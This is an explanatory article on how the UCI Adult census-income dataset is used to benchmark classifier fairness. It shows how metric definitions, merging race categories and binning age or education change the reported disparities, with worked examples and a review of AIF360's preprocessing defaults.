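# The UCI Adult Income Dataset as a Fairness Benchmark: How Grouping and Preprocessing Affect Its Results

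## What is the Adult dataset, and how is fairness measured on it?

The Adult dataset, also known as Census Income, is a table of 48,842 working people who took part in a US government survey in March 1994. Each row describes one person, with 14 columns for details such as age, education, occupation, race and sex, and a fifteenth showing whether their yearly income was above $50,000. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then both at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, released the table in 1996 for testing classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. Researchers usually train a classifier to predict the fifteenth column from the others. Since 2009 they have also used the dataset to study fairness, and it is the most often used tabular dataset in that work. Fairness here means only whether a classifier's results differ between groups, such as men and women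 or White and Black people, and whether a correction narrows the difference.

A fairness result on Adult depends on both the classifier and how researchers prepare the data. They must decide whether to keep the five race categories or merge them into two, how to handle rows with missing values, and whether to treat age in years or in bands. Two papers can therefore both report results on Adult but compare different groups of people. To work out how much these decisions matter, readers need to know what the dataset contains and what the fairness metrics measure.

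### Rows, columns and filters

Each row in the Adult dataset represents one respondent to the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the US government uses to produce its unemployment figures. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), trained interviewers asked the questions in person or by phone, and respondents chose their own sex and race from a fixed list. Some respondents lived in the same household, but the dataset doesn't show which ones.

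Becker took his rows from a much larger file. According to the dataset's download page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), he kept people who were at least 17 years old, had an income above $100, worked at least one hour a week and had a survey weight above 1. A survey weight is the number of people in the population that a respondent represents. The page names the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several things. Ding, Hardt and colleagues first identified it in *Retiring Adult* (2021) as the CPS's yearly income supplement, by rebuilding the table from census records.

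The filters were meant to produce reasonably clean records, but they also changed who is in the table. The Census Bureau designed the survey to represent the US population, while Adult leaves out children, most retired people and anyone else who reported no working hours. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so about two-thirds of the rows describe men.

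| Column | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| age | Age in years | 17 to 90 |
| workclass | Type of employer, or self-employment | 8 categories, some blanks |
| fnlwgt | Survey weight | 12,285 to 1,490,400 |
| education | Highest level of schooling | 16 categories |
| education-num | The same level as a number | 1 to 16 |
| marital-status | Marital status | 7 categories |
| occupation | Broad type of job | 14 categories, some blanks |
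| relationship | Role in the household, such as Husband or Own-child | 6 categories |
| race | Race | White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo, Other |
| sex | Sex | Female, Male |
| capital-gain | Profit from selling assets | $0 to $99,999 |
| capital-loss | Loss from selling assets | $0 to $4,356 |
| hours-per-week | Usual working hours | 1 to 99 |
| native-country | Country of birth | 41 categories, some blanks |
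| income (the label) | Income above $50,000 or not | >50K, <=50K |

Education appears twice among these columns. The relationship column reveals sex, since anyone with the value "Husband" is almost certainly a man. Researchers call such a feature a proxy for a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic across which they compare a model's results. Capital gain is zero for about 92% of people. There is no column for wages, so a classifier has to infer income from a person's circumstances. The label is coarse because Becker and Kohavi kept only whether each person's income was above $50,000.

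The donors randomly split the data into two fixed files, one with 32,561 rows for training a classifier and one with 16,281 rows for testing it. Across both files, 23.93% of people have incomes above $50,000. The baseline for accuracy is therefore about 76%, which a classifier can reach by predicting "below" for everyone.

Kohavi used the data in a 1996 paper that proposed a hybrid of two standard classifiers, decision trees and naive Bayes. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the original notes, lists early results. On rows with no missing values, Kohavi's hybrid got 14.1% of cases wrong, an ordinary decision tree 15.5%, naive Bayes 16.1%, and a method that copies the label of the most similar known person 21.4%. The notes describe the data as a "Hard domain with a nice number of records". A quarter of a century later, Ding and colleagues trained a modern classifier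 on their close reconstruction of the table and still got 13.6% wrong. The columns probably do not contain enough information to do much better.

### From classifier test to fairness benchmark

Nothing in those notes concerns fairness. The dataset became a fairness benchmark because it happened to record sex, race and age alongside an outcome that people care about. The earliest fairness paper known to have used it is *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009). Because a classifier picks up whatever unwanted dependencies exist in its training data, they looked for an accurate model whose predictions would be independent of a given two-valued attribute. A 2008 paper on discrimination in data mining had used a German credit dataset, but that dataset has only 1,000 rows and never became as popular.

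In 2013 Zemel and colleagues published learning fair representations, a method that re-encodes each person's data so that both groups receive positive predictions at similar rates, while keeping as much of the original information as possible. Ding and colleagues credit this much-cited paper with popularising Adult. Later researchers used the method as a standard baseline, which gave them a reason to test their own methods on Adult too.

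Software also helped Adult spread. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, two free toolkits for measuring and reducing disparities, include it among a handful of ready-made examples, so a researcher can load it in a few lines of code. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, a 2025 study that ran Adult and four other datasets through IBM's toolkit, describes them as data that "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning for fairness research". Preprocessing means preparing the data before training by selecting, cleaning, grouping and encoding it. Whoever wrote the loading code has already done some of this, and a user may never notice.

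Estimates of how often researchers use Adult vary with the set of papers counted. In 2021, Ding and colleagues used Google Scholar to estimate that more than 300 fairness papers had used it. Fabris and colleagues examined 558 fairness articles published by a set list of conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021, and found Adult in 118 of them. The next most used datasets were COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants in Florida, with 81 articles, and German Credit, with 35. The two totals for Adult are compatible because Google Scholar covers far more than those venues.

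Adult was still widely used in later counts. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 pairings of a paper with a tabular dataset from the same period, and Adult accounted for 84. It also checked 2023 papers from two large conferences, where Adult was still first with 13 uses, ahead of 10 for the newer census datasets that Ding and colleagues had built to replace it. Adult's share had dropped from 30% to 20%, though 13 uses are little evidence of a trend. Some specialities rely on Adult more heavily. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers methods that train one model across many devices or organisations without pooling their data, found Adult in 33 of 48 works and calls it overused. Adult was still one of two main benchmarks in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

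Fabris and colleagues think Adult remained popular because influential early papers had used it, which gave later researchers an incentive to use it too. They also grant that it has some merits. The data come from real people and include protected attributes, and the groups differ in how often they have the positive label. A result on Adult also reassures reviewers that nobody invented the data to suit the method. These are decent reasons to use Adult for a first test, but weaker reasons to treat the result as evidence about lending or hiring, and Fabris and colleagues recommend scepticism towards papers that do so.

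### Four measures

Measuring fairness on Adult requires two groups to compare and a definition of the good outcome, which by convention is a prediction of "above $50,000". The prediction itself benefits nobody, so researchers imagine a decision that might depend on it. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a stand-in for a bank's judgement of loan applicants.

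Write Y = 1 for a person whose true income is above $50,000, and Ŷ = 1 for a person whom the classifier places above it. P(Ŷ = 1 | women) is then the share of women whom the classifier places above $50,000. The simplest measure, the demographic parity difference, compares this share between the groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | women)

At zero, the imagined bank lends to men and women at the same rate, whatever they actually earn. The disparate impact ratio uses the same two shares but divides them, with the disadvantaged group on top:

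P(Ŷ = 1 | women) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | men)

A ratio of 1 means equality, and a lower number means a worse result for women. Besse and colleagues trace the customary threshold of 0.8 to the "four-fifths rule", which California's Fair Employment Practice Commission introduced in 1971. The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same facts. If a bank lends to 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5. If it lends to 92% of men and 91% of women, the difference is still one point, but the ratio is 0.99.

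An obvious objection to both is that they ignore the truth. A bank might reasonably lend at different rates to groups with different incomes. The equal opportunity difference meets the objection by looking only at people who really are above $50,000 and comparing the true positive rate, the share of them that the classifier finds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, women)

The measure works the same way for race. Ding and colleagues trained a classifier on their reconstruction of Adult. It correctly identified 58.0% of the White people with high incomes and 46.5% of the Black people with high incomes, so its equal opportunity difference was 11.5 percentage points.

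A classifier can also err in people's favour, by placing someone above $50,000 who is in fact below it. The share of people with lower incomes to whom this happens is the false positive rate. The equalized odds difference takes both kinds of rate into account and reports the larger gap:

max( |TPR(men) − TPR(women)| , |FPR(men) − FPR(women)| )

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

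Researchers do not all use these names in the same way. Le Quy and colleagues add the two gaps together, so their equalized odds measure runs from 0 to 2. Simson and colleagues report an "equalized odds difference" that compares only true positive rates, which makes it an equal opportunity difference. If a classifier's true positive rates differ by 0.04 and its false positive rates by 0.09, its equalized odds difference is 0.09 on the definition above, 0.13 for Le Quy and colleagues, and 0.04 for Simson and colleagues. Simson and colleagues also put the higher share on top in the disparate impact ratio, so a ratio of 0.36 in another paper would be about 2.8 in theirs.

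### Labels and predictions

Demographic parity and disparate impact depend only on the share of positives in each group, so one can calculate them without a classifier by replacing the prediction Ŷ in their formulas with the true label Y. Each share is then the group's base rate, the proportion of its members whose true label is positive.

Besse and colleagues did this for sex and got a ratio of 0.3597, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.343 to 0.377. The base rates follow from figures already given. Call the men's base rate m; the women's is then 0.3597m. Together, 32,650 men and 16,192 women have to supply 23.93% of 48,842 people, which is about 11,688:

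32,650 × m + 16,192 × 0.3597m = 11,688

Solving the equation gives m = 0.304, so about 30.4% of the men in Adult and 10.9% of the women have incomes above $50,000. That is roughly 9,920 men and 1,770 women. The two shares differ by 19.5 percentage points. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.36, less than half the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. For the ratio to reach 0.8, about 24% of the women would need incomes above $50,000.

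These two numbers are the shares of men and women in a filtered 1994 sample whose incomes were above a particular threshold, so they describe the data and don't depend on any model. Numbers calculated from predictions describe a model and the people it was tested on. The equal opportunity and equalized odds differences require predictions because they compare them with the true outcomes.

The base rates still affect the scores a model can get. A classifier that is never wrong has equal opportunity and equalized odds differences of zero, but its demographic parity difference is 19.5 points because its predictions reproduce the gap in base rates. A classifier that predicts an income below $50,000 for everyone scores zero on all three differences but is useless, so a fairness score means little without the model's accuracy.

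Something similar holds between these extremes. The share of a group that a classifier places above $50,000 is

TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

If the true and false positive rates are the same for men and women, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

demographic parity difference = (TPR − FPR) × (0.304 − 0.109)

If a classifier has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both men and women, its parity gap on Adult is 10.7 points. A classifier can therefore have an equalized odds difference of zero and still predict an income above $50,000 far more often for men than for women. Closing that gap requires either making the error rates unequal or making the predictions unrelated to income. The parity gap depends partly on the model and partly on the labels, and a paper that reports only the gap doesn't let readers separate the two.

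Real classifiers tend to widen the gap in the labels. Besse and colleagues trained four common types (logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting and a neural network) and calculated the disparate impact ratio of their predictions. For sex, all four ratios were below the labels' ratio of 0.36. The classifiers missed people with high incomes more often than people with low ones, and this difference was larger among women. A likely reason is that classifiers normally predict whichever outcome is more probable. If 40 of 100 people with nearly identical entries in every column have incomes above $50,000, the most accurate single prediction for all 100 is "below", which misclassifies those 40. In a group with a low base rate, a larger share of the people with high incomes are likely to be misclassified this way.

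Besse and colleagues tried two simple remedies, and neither did much. They first trained the classifiers on equal numbers of men and women by drawing 16,192 of the men at random. The pattern hardly changed, which makes sense because dropping men at random doesn't change their base rate. They then deleted the sex column. Accuracy and the disparate impact ratio stayed almost the same, most likely because the classifiers could infer a person's sex from the remaining columns.

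## What is lost when its race and sex categories are merged?

Adult has only two values for sex, so sex needs no regrouping. Race has five, which researchers often reduce to two before measuring fairness. Replacing detailed values with fewer, broader ones is called coarsening, or binarisation when only two groups remain, such as White and Non-White. Binarising race keeps every row but changes which people a fairness measure compares.

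### The five race values

YData's *Dataset statistics* (2024), an automated profile of Adult's training file, gives these counts:

| Race | People | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| White | 27,816 | 85.4% |
| Black | 3,124 | 9.6% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,039 | 3.2% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 311 | 1.0% |
| Other | 271 | 0.8% |

The same file has 21,790 men and 10,771 women.

Four of the five race values match categories in a 1977 directive from the Office of Management and Budget that set standards for US federal statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the directive listed American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White as the basic races, and classified Hispanic origin separately. IPUMS CPS, an archive of the survey's files, reports that the income supplement from which Adult comes recorded only "white", "negro" and "other" until it adopted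 Adult's five values in 1988. The supplement dropped "other" in 1997, so it used that exact list for nine years.

That history supports Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), who object in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when governments and other institutions define and redefine the categories. Someone who answered "other" in 1994 could not have given that answer three years later. Hanna and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon racial categories, though, and they oppose a proposal to replace them with groups that an algorithm finds in the data, because race affects people's lives whatever its origins.

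The 1994 categories also have omissions, the largest of which is Hispanic origin. EPI's *Methodology*, a guide to the survey's race variables, explains that interviewers asked about it in a separate question on origin or descent. Adult has no column for the answer. Hispanic people can be of any race, so some of them are in the White group, but a researcher can't tell how many. The country-of-birth column helps a little, since it includes Mexico, Cuba and El Salvador, but it doesn't identify Hispanic people born in the United States.

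The dataset puts Asians and Pacific Islanders in one race category. Country of birth can again distinguish some immigrants, such as those from Japan, Laos or India, but not people born in the US. Respondents also could not report more than one race. Both rules changed in January 2003, when the Current Population Survey began to accept several races per person and separated Asians from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Several major changes affect the Current Population Survey (household) data*, 2003).

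It is hard to know who the 271 people under "Other" are. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) cites research on the 2000 census in which 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also reported being Hispanic. The same may be true in Adult, but the table doesn't include the data needed to check.

### Merging and deleting

By default, the Adult loading function in AIF360, IBM's toolkit, labels White people "privileged" and puts everyone else into one "unprivileged" group. This changes only the protected attribute, which the toolkit uses to compare groups. The race column the classifier learns from keeps its five values, unless the user asks for numeric columns only. A classifier can therefore treat Black and Asian people differently while the fairness measure counts them as one group.

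Merging categories into two groups, the default, suits methods that accept only two. Calders and colleagues designed their 2009 method for a binary attribute, as did many later researchers. Wang and colleagues examined 26 well-cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms and found that ten of the algorithms could handle only binary attributes. Researchers also defined fairness measures with two groups in mind, as Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues note in *Inside the Black Box* (2024), a study of predictions about college students. Studies that compare a privileged group with an unprivileged one usually report only the size of the gap. Gándara and colleagues compare several groups, so they keep the gap's sign to show which group has the lower rate.

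Convention is probably another reason for merging the categories. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) presents a way to extend two-group methods to any number of subgroups, but its experiment on Adult codes race as White and non-White. Combined with sex, this gives four subgroups, although the data would allow ten. The experiment drops rows with unknown values, and 38,903 of the remaining 45,222 people are White.

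A researcher can also get two groups by keeping only the White and Black rows and dropping the others. In the training file, this removes 1,621 people, or 5% of the total. The remaining data allow a clean comparison of White and Black people but no conclusions about anyone else. Merging keeps those 1,621 people but makes it unclear whom the result describes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) merges all non-White people on Adult but keeps only the two largest racial groups on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Its racial disparities on the two datasets therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

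*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) combines the two practices on Adult alone. It moves the Amer-Indian-Eskimo group into "Other" because the group is so small, then randomly deletes 75% of the White rows to make the groups more even. The deletion barely changes the White base rate, but it cuts White people from roughly 86% of the data to 60%, which lowers the base rate of the whole table. A classifier that predicts "below $50,000" for everyone is then right about 79% of the time, up from 76%, so accuracy figures from this version of Adult are not comparable with the usual ones.

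### The merged rate is a weighted average

Barach reports that 25.4% of White people in Adult have incomes above $50,000, compared with 15.3% of non-White people, a gap of 10.1 percentage points. *FairTest* (2015), which introduced a tool for finding unwarranted associations in data, reported the races separately. In a sample of half the dataset, about 12% of Black people, 25% of White people and 27% of Asian people had incomes above $50,000.

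The merged figure follows from the separate ones. If a group has n people and a base rate of r, it contributes n × r people with high incomes. The merged base rate is the total of these contributions divided by the total number of people:

merged rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

For the Black and Asian-Pacific Islander people in the training file, this gives

(3,124 × 12% + 1,039 × 27%) ÷ (3,124 + 1,039) = 15.7%

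Including the remaining 582 people, in the Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other groups, lowers the figure to Barach's 15.3%. This implies that their combined base rate is about 12%, though rounding in the inputs means it could be anywhere from 8% to 16%.

| Group | Share of Non-White people | Above $50,000 | Points below White | Ratio to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 66% | 12% | 13 | 0.47 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 22% | 27% | −2 | 1.06 |
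| Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other | 12% | about 12% | 13 | 0.47 |
| All Non-White | 100% | 15.3% | 10 | 0.60 |

The merged gap is also a weighted average, this time of the separate gaps:

0.66 × 13 + 0.22 × (−2) + 0.12 × 13 ≈ 10

The merged figure understates the gap between White and Black people by about three points, or nearly a quarter. It also hides the slightly higher base rate of Asian and Pacific Islander people compared with White people. That two-point lead may be chance, since a sample of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of nearly three points, but the data clearly don't support the ten-point deficit a reader would assume from the merged figure. Merging hides a similar difference in the disparate impact ratio. The merged group fails the four-fifths rule at 0.60 and Black people fail it at 0.47, while Asian and Pacific Islander people pass.

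Because the merged rate weights each group by its size, the White/Non-White gap can change even when each group's own rate stays the same. In a sample with the same base rates but equal numbers of Black and Asian people in the Non-White group, the merged rate would be 19.5% and the gap only six points. If almost nine in ten were Asian, the gap would vanish, even though the rate for Black people would still be 12%. So two datasets, or two subsets of Adult, may have different White/Non-White gaps because the makeup of their Non-White groups differs.

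The true positive rate for a merged group is an average over only its members with high incomes. In the Non-White group, about 39% of those members are Asian or Pacific Islander, although Asian and Pacific Islander people make up only 22% of the group. Their results therefore affect the equal opportunity difference far more than their share of the group would suggest. Ding and colleagues' classifier produced a difference of 11.5 points between White and Black people. If it did as well for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for White people, and as badly for the two smallest groups as for Black people, the difference between White and Non-White people would be only seven points.

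Merging categories also allows fairness interventions, the methods that try to reduce a disparity, to equalize the two groups without helping everyone in the merged one. Suppose a classifier's predictions match the true labels, and a method must give White and Non-White people the same share of positive predictions without changing anything for White people. It has to add about 480 positive predictions in the Non-White group. The training file has about 760 Asian and Pacific Islander people with incomes below $50,000, so all 480 could go to them. Their share of positives would rise from 27% to 73%, Black people's would stay at 12%, and the demographic parity difference between White and Non-White people would be zero. No sensible method would aim for this, but a two-group constraint allows it, and under AIF360's default the classifier still has the race column that would make it possible.

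Each race category in Adult combines men and women, whose overall base rates are 30.4% and 10.9%. A racial group with these same rates but equal numbers of men and women would have a base rate of 20.7%, compared with 23.9% for the whole dataset. Some of the difference between two races can therefore come from their proportions of men and women. A race's average can also hide where its disadvantage is greatest. *FairTest* found that Black people fared especially badly among those under 42 who worked fewer than 55 hours a week, and worse still among federal employees.

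### How researchers choose racial categories

Papers seldom explain why they group people as they do. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers that dealt with race and fairness at FAccT, a leading conference in the field, between 2018 and 2020. Only 24 of them named specific racial categories, and those 24 used 14 different schemes. Eleven compared Black with White people, three compared White with non-White, two compared Black with non-Black, and eight used more than two races. Two computer-vision papers measured skin tone instead. No paper used the exact categories of the US census.

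These papers used many datasets, so the counts don't measure how often researchers merge race categories on Adult. They do suggest that AIF360's White/Non-White split was not the standard choice, at least at this conference. The field's most common scheme, a Black/White comparison, leaves out any people of other races, while AIF360's default groups them with Black people, so the two schemes produce different numbers on the same dataset.

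Abdu and colleagues also checked whether papers gave reasons for their categories. Thirteen of the 60 did, including nine of the 24 that used specific categories. Only three of those 24 disclosed how they had classified multiracial people. Four papers used different schemes in different analyses, and only one of them gave a reason, which was that it had combined groups with few observations. Authors who justified their categories cited the form in which the data came, earlier research, the reliability of the labels, relevance to the problem, or technical limits. One comparison of fairness methods, for instance, set the privileged group to 1 and every other value to 0 because some of its algorithms required a binary attribute.

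One person did all the study's coding, the sample covers three years of one conference, and Abdu and colleagues make no claim beyond it. They accept that schemes may reasonably differ, because different groups matter in different settings, but they object that readers can't tell whether a scheme was chosen carefully or for convenience. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a similar complaint about later work and adds that papers rarely examine how people are placed in categories.

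### When merging helps

There are good reasons to merge categories, the strongest being the shortage of data. The two smallest groups in Adult's training file have 582 members combined, and perhaps 70 of them earn more than $50,000. A true positive rate for either group would depend on a few dozen people in the training file and even fewer in the test file.

Small groups make disparities harder to correct as well as to measure. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) kept all five race values and adjusted a classifier to equalise true positive rates across them. The adjustment left an average error of 0.60 points on the training data but 4.71 points on the test data. For sex, the same procedure left errors of 0.09 and 0.43 points. The race adjustment probably fitted quirks of a few people in the smallest groups that did not recur in the test data.

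Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off using newer census data on California instead of Adult. These data record detailed origins, so the researchers could treat Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms with each grouping. They then scored every model on the most detailed grouping, by the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups.

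Algorithms trained with the detailed labels often did not score best, even though the score depended on those labels. When the task was to predict long journeys to work, the best result, a largest difference of 0.03, came from an algorithm trained with two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit when groups are small, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated alike. No grouping was best for every algorithm and task.

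The results were equally mixed for people who had answered "Other". One version of the training data kept them as a separate group, another moved each person into the racial group of whoever had the most similar record, and a third left them out. Keeping them separate usually gave the most accurate predictions for this group when predicting employment. For income, which is closer to Adult's task, moving them worked better with two of the algorithms.

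These experiments support merging groups during training, as something to try and check, but not during evaluation. Wang and colleagues had to measure a coarse grouping's effect on the detailed groups to discover that it worked, and they recommend evaluating on the finest categories available, with error bars for the small ones. AIF360's default for Adult does roughly the reverse, giving the classifier five race categories but using only two in the evaluation.

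The need for exactly two groups is a weaker reason to merge categories than it was. Most of the algorithms in Wang and colleagues' review could already handle more, and the measures extend easily. Researchers can report each group's difference from White people, or the largest difference between any two groups. On Adult's labels the largest difference is about 15 points, between Asian-Pacific Islander and Black people, and the White/Non-White split removes that comparison. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, provide versions of the common measures for any number of groups and free software to calculate them. They criticise comparing one category with all the rest, because the rest may differ greatly among themselves. They focus mainly on outcomes with several values, such as credit tiers, but the same arithmetic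 applies to a Non-White group.

Merging Adult's race categories for an analysis protects nobody's privacy, because all five have been public since 1996. Privacy is a better reason to publish broader categories in a new dataset, where a rare racial category combined with age, occupation and country of birth might identify somebody.

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced the new race categories in 2003, it counted Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people of several races in its national employment totals but published no separate estimates for them because the samples were too small. A paper on Adult could likewise give separate results for White, Black and Asian-Pacific Islander people, include everyone else in the overall figures, and state that this group, 582 people in the training file, is too small for separate results.

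### When race is itself an estimate

Many organisations never record race, so anyone auditing them has to estimate it from other information. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, used Adult to study a kind of coarsening that occurs in such audits. Using the 30,162 training rows without missing values, Kurbucz reduced race to four classes by merging the Amer-Indian-Eskimo category into "Other". Kurbucz then set the race column aside and trained a classifier to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each class from occupation, household role, region of birth and other columns.

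Analysts often replace such probabilities with the most likely class, so someone with a 55% chance of being White and a 45% chance of being Black is recorded as White. Kurbucz proves that this distorts estimated group differences unless the discarded information is uncorrelated with what remains, which it rarely is. Four classes allow three independent comparisons, each a mixture of differences between races. On Adult, labels based on the most likely class kept 46%, 72% and 90% of the signal in these comparisons, so no single correction factor could undo the loss.

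The error can also make estimates look more precise than they are. In a simulation with 8,000 people, confidence intervals based on the most likely class were 39% narrower than those based on the full probabilities. The narrower intervals contained the true value only 1% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time.

Adult records race, so Kurbucz could check the estimates against the true figures. Even with the full probabilities, only one of the three comparisons was close, with an estimate of 0.034 against a true figure of 0.028. The other two estimates were about seven times too large, probably because the columns used to guess race, such as occupation, also affect income directly, and the method attributed their effects to race. Kurbucz calls the audit a cautionary instance and draws no conclusion about racial disparities. The audit is only indirect evidence about merging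 recorded categories, because in that case the analyst knows which group each person reported.

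## How are age and education grouped, and what depends on the cut points?

Ages and education levels have a natural order, so researchers who group them must decide where to cut, whereas merging race categories only requires deciding which ones to combine. Some researchers using Adult treat age as the protected attribute and cut it into groups to compare. Moving one of these cuts can change the fairness measure even if every prediction stays the same. Others group values to simplify a classifier's inputs, and might replace exact ages with decades in a study that compares men with women. Moving a cut in the inputs can change the predictions themselves.

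### Where to cut age

The age column from the UCI Machine Learning Repository has 74 values, one for each year of age. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) groups them by decade. An example on RDocumentation, a reference site for R, cuts at 25, 45 and 65 and labels the groups young, middle-aged, senior and old. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) uses bands from under 16 to 75 and over, although nobody in Adult is under 17. It also treats income differences by age as lawful, on the grounds that age reflects experience and seniority.

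Other researchers split age in two. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) turns every column into yes-or-no values and names its protected age column "age45". Its stated rule is to cut ordered columns at the median, which for age in Adult would be 37, so age was apparently an exception. Other two-way splits separate people under 25 from everyone older, or people aged 25 to 60 from everyone else. None of these cuts falls at 40, the age at which US federal law begins to protect workers from age discrimination, though grouping age by decade does allow a comparison at that point.

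The choice of age cut point matters because income rises with age and then falls. Calmon and colleagues plotted the share of people with high incomes by age and education, and found it was highest among the middle-aged and the well educated. Splitting age into two groups will therefore put people with different income levels in the same group.

A worked example shows how much the cut can matter. Suppose that 17% of people are under 25, 75% are 25 to 60 and 8% are over 60, and that 2%, 29% and 22% of these groups have incomes above $50,000. The figures are invented, but they average out at 24%, as in Adult. A merged group's rate is again an average weighted by size, so the same people give three very different results:

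| Comparison | Rate in first group | Rate in second group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 / 25 and over | 2% | 28% | 26 | 0.07 |
| Under 25 or over 60 / 25 to 60 | 8% | 29% | 21 | 0.29 |
| Over 60 / 60 and under | 22% | 24% | 2 | 0.92 |

Age appears to matter little when the groups are split at 60, and the ratio between them passes the four-fifths rule. Splitting at 25 instead produces a larger gap than the one between men and women.

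In the middle row, about two-thirds of the people in the first group are under 25, but 84% of those with high incomes are over 60. A demographic parity difference for this split would therefore mostly describe how a classifier treats young people, and an equal opportunity difference how it treats old people. A paper that reported both as results for "the disadvantaged age group" would be reporting on two different sets of people.

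### A rank that looks like a number of years

The table lists the 16 education levels in the training file, their education-num values, and the groups that AIF360 uses for them in a reduced version of Adult.

| Number | Level | People | Above $50,000 | Women | AIF360 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preschool | 51 | 0% | 31% | <6 |
| 2 | 1st-4th grade | 168 | 4% | 27% | <6 |
| 3 | 5th-6th grade | 333 | 5% | 25% | <6 |
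| 4 | 7th-8th grade | 646 | 6% | 25% | <6 |
| 5 | 9th grade | 514 | 5% | 28% | <6 |
| 6 | 10th grade | 933 | 7% | 32% | 6 |
| 7 | 11th grade | 1,175 | 5% | 37% | 7 |
| 8 | 12th grade, no diploma | 433 | 8% | 33% | 8 |
| 9 | High-school graduate | 10,501 | 16% | 32% | 9 |
| 10 | Some college | 7,291 | 19% | 38% | 10 |
| 11 | Associate degree, vocational | 1,382 | 26% | 36% | 11 |
| 12 | Associate degree, academic | 1,067 | 25% | 39% | 12 |
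| 13 | Bachelor's degree | 5,355 | 41% | 30% | >12 |
| 14 | Master's degree | 1,723 | 56% | 31% | >12 |
| 15 | Professional school | 576 | 73% | 16% | >12 |
| 16 | Doctorate | 413 | 74% | 21% | >12 |

Education-num is a rank of education levels, although the documentation of Deepchecks, a tool for testing machine-learning models, describes it as "Number of years of education", as do several other guides. A US high-school graduate has normally spent 12 years at school but has an education-num of 9. The steps between ranks are uneven. Going from 2 to 3 means about two more grades, going from 8 to 9 means getting the diploma, and 11 and 12 are two kinds of associate degree that usually take equally long.

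Misreading education-num as years of schooling has probably affected a published finding. Calmon and colleagues report that their method raised the share of women with high incomes most for educated older women and for "younger women with only 8 years of education". They describe education as "quantized to years", and AIF360's adaptation of their code takes its "Education Years" from education-num. If the original code did too, these women had reached the twelfth grade and left without a diploma, but a reader would think they had left school at about 14. Calmon and colleagues repeat the phrase in a short guide to their software.

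Coarser groupings of education usually merge the lower levels and keep more detail at the top. DiCE, a toolkit that explains a prediction by showing what would have changed it, merges all levels below a high-school diploma into "School" and combines the two associate degrees, which leaves eight levels. The 2018 study with the age45 column uses the coarsest grouping, a single yes-or-no column for university education.

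### The version that AIF360 adopted

Calmon and colleagues designed a fairness intervention that randomly changes some people's recorded age, education or income before training, with probabilities chosen so that income depends less on the protected attributes. Setting those probabilities requires knowing the share of people with each combination of values, and in a table with many detailed columns, most combinations are rare or missing. They therefore kept very few columns and grouped the values. AIF360's implementation of the method is based on their code, and AIF360 also includes a reduced version of Adult adapted from theirs.

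The reduced version takes four steps:

1. Round each age down to its decade. People of 17 to 19 go under 10, people in their twenties under 20 and so on, with everyone of 70 or over in one group. This gives seven age groups.
2. Take education-num, merge 1 to 5 into "<6" and 13 to 16 into ">12", and keep the numbers between. This gives nine education groups.
3. Code race as White or not, and sex as male or female.
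4. Drop the other ten columns: workclass, fnlwgt, the named education column, marital status, occupation, relationship, capital gain, capital loss, hours per week and native country.

Each age and education group then becomes its own yes-or-no column, so a classifier's inputs are 16 of these columns plus sex and race. All 48,842 people remain, because the three columns with missing values are among those dropped. AIF360's full version of Adult excludes 3,620 people because they have missing values.

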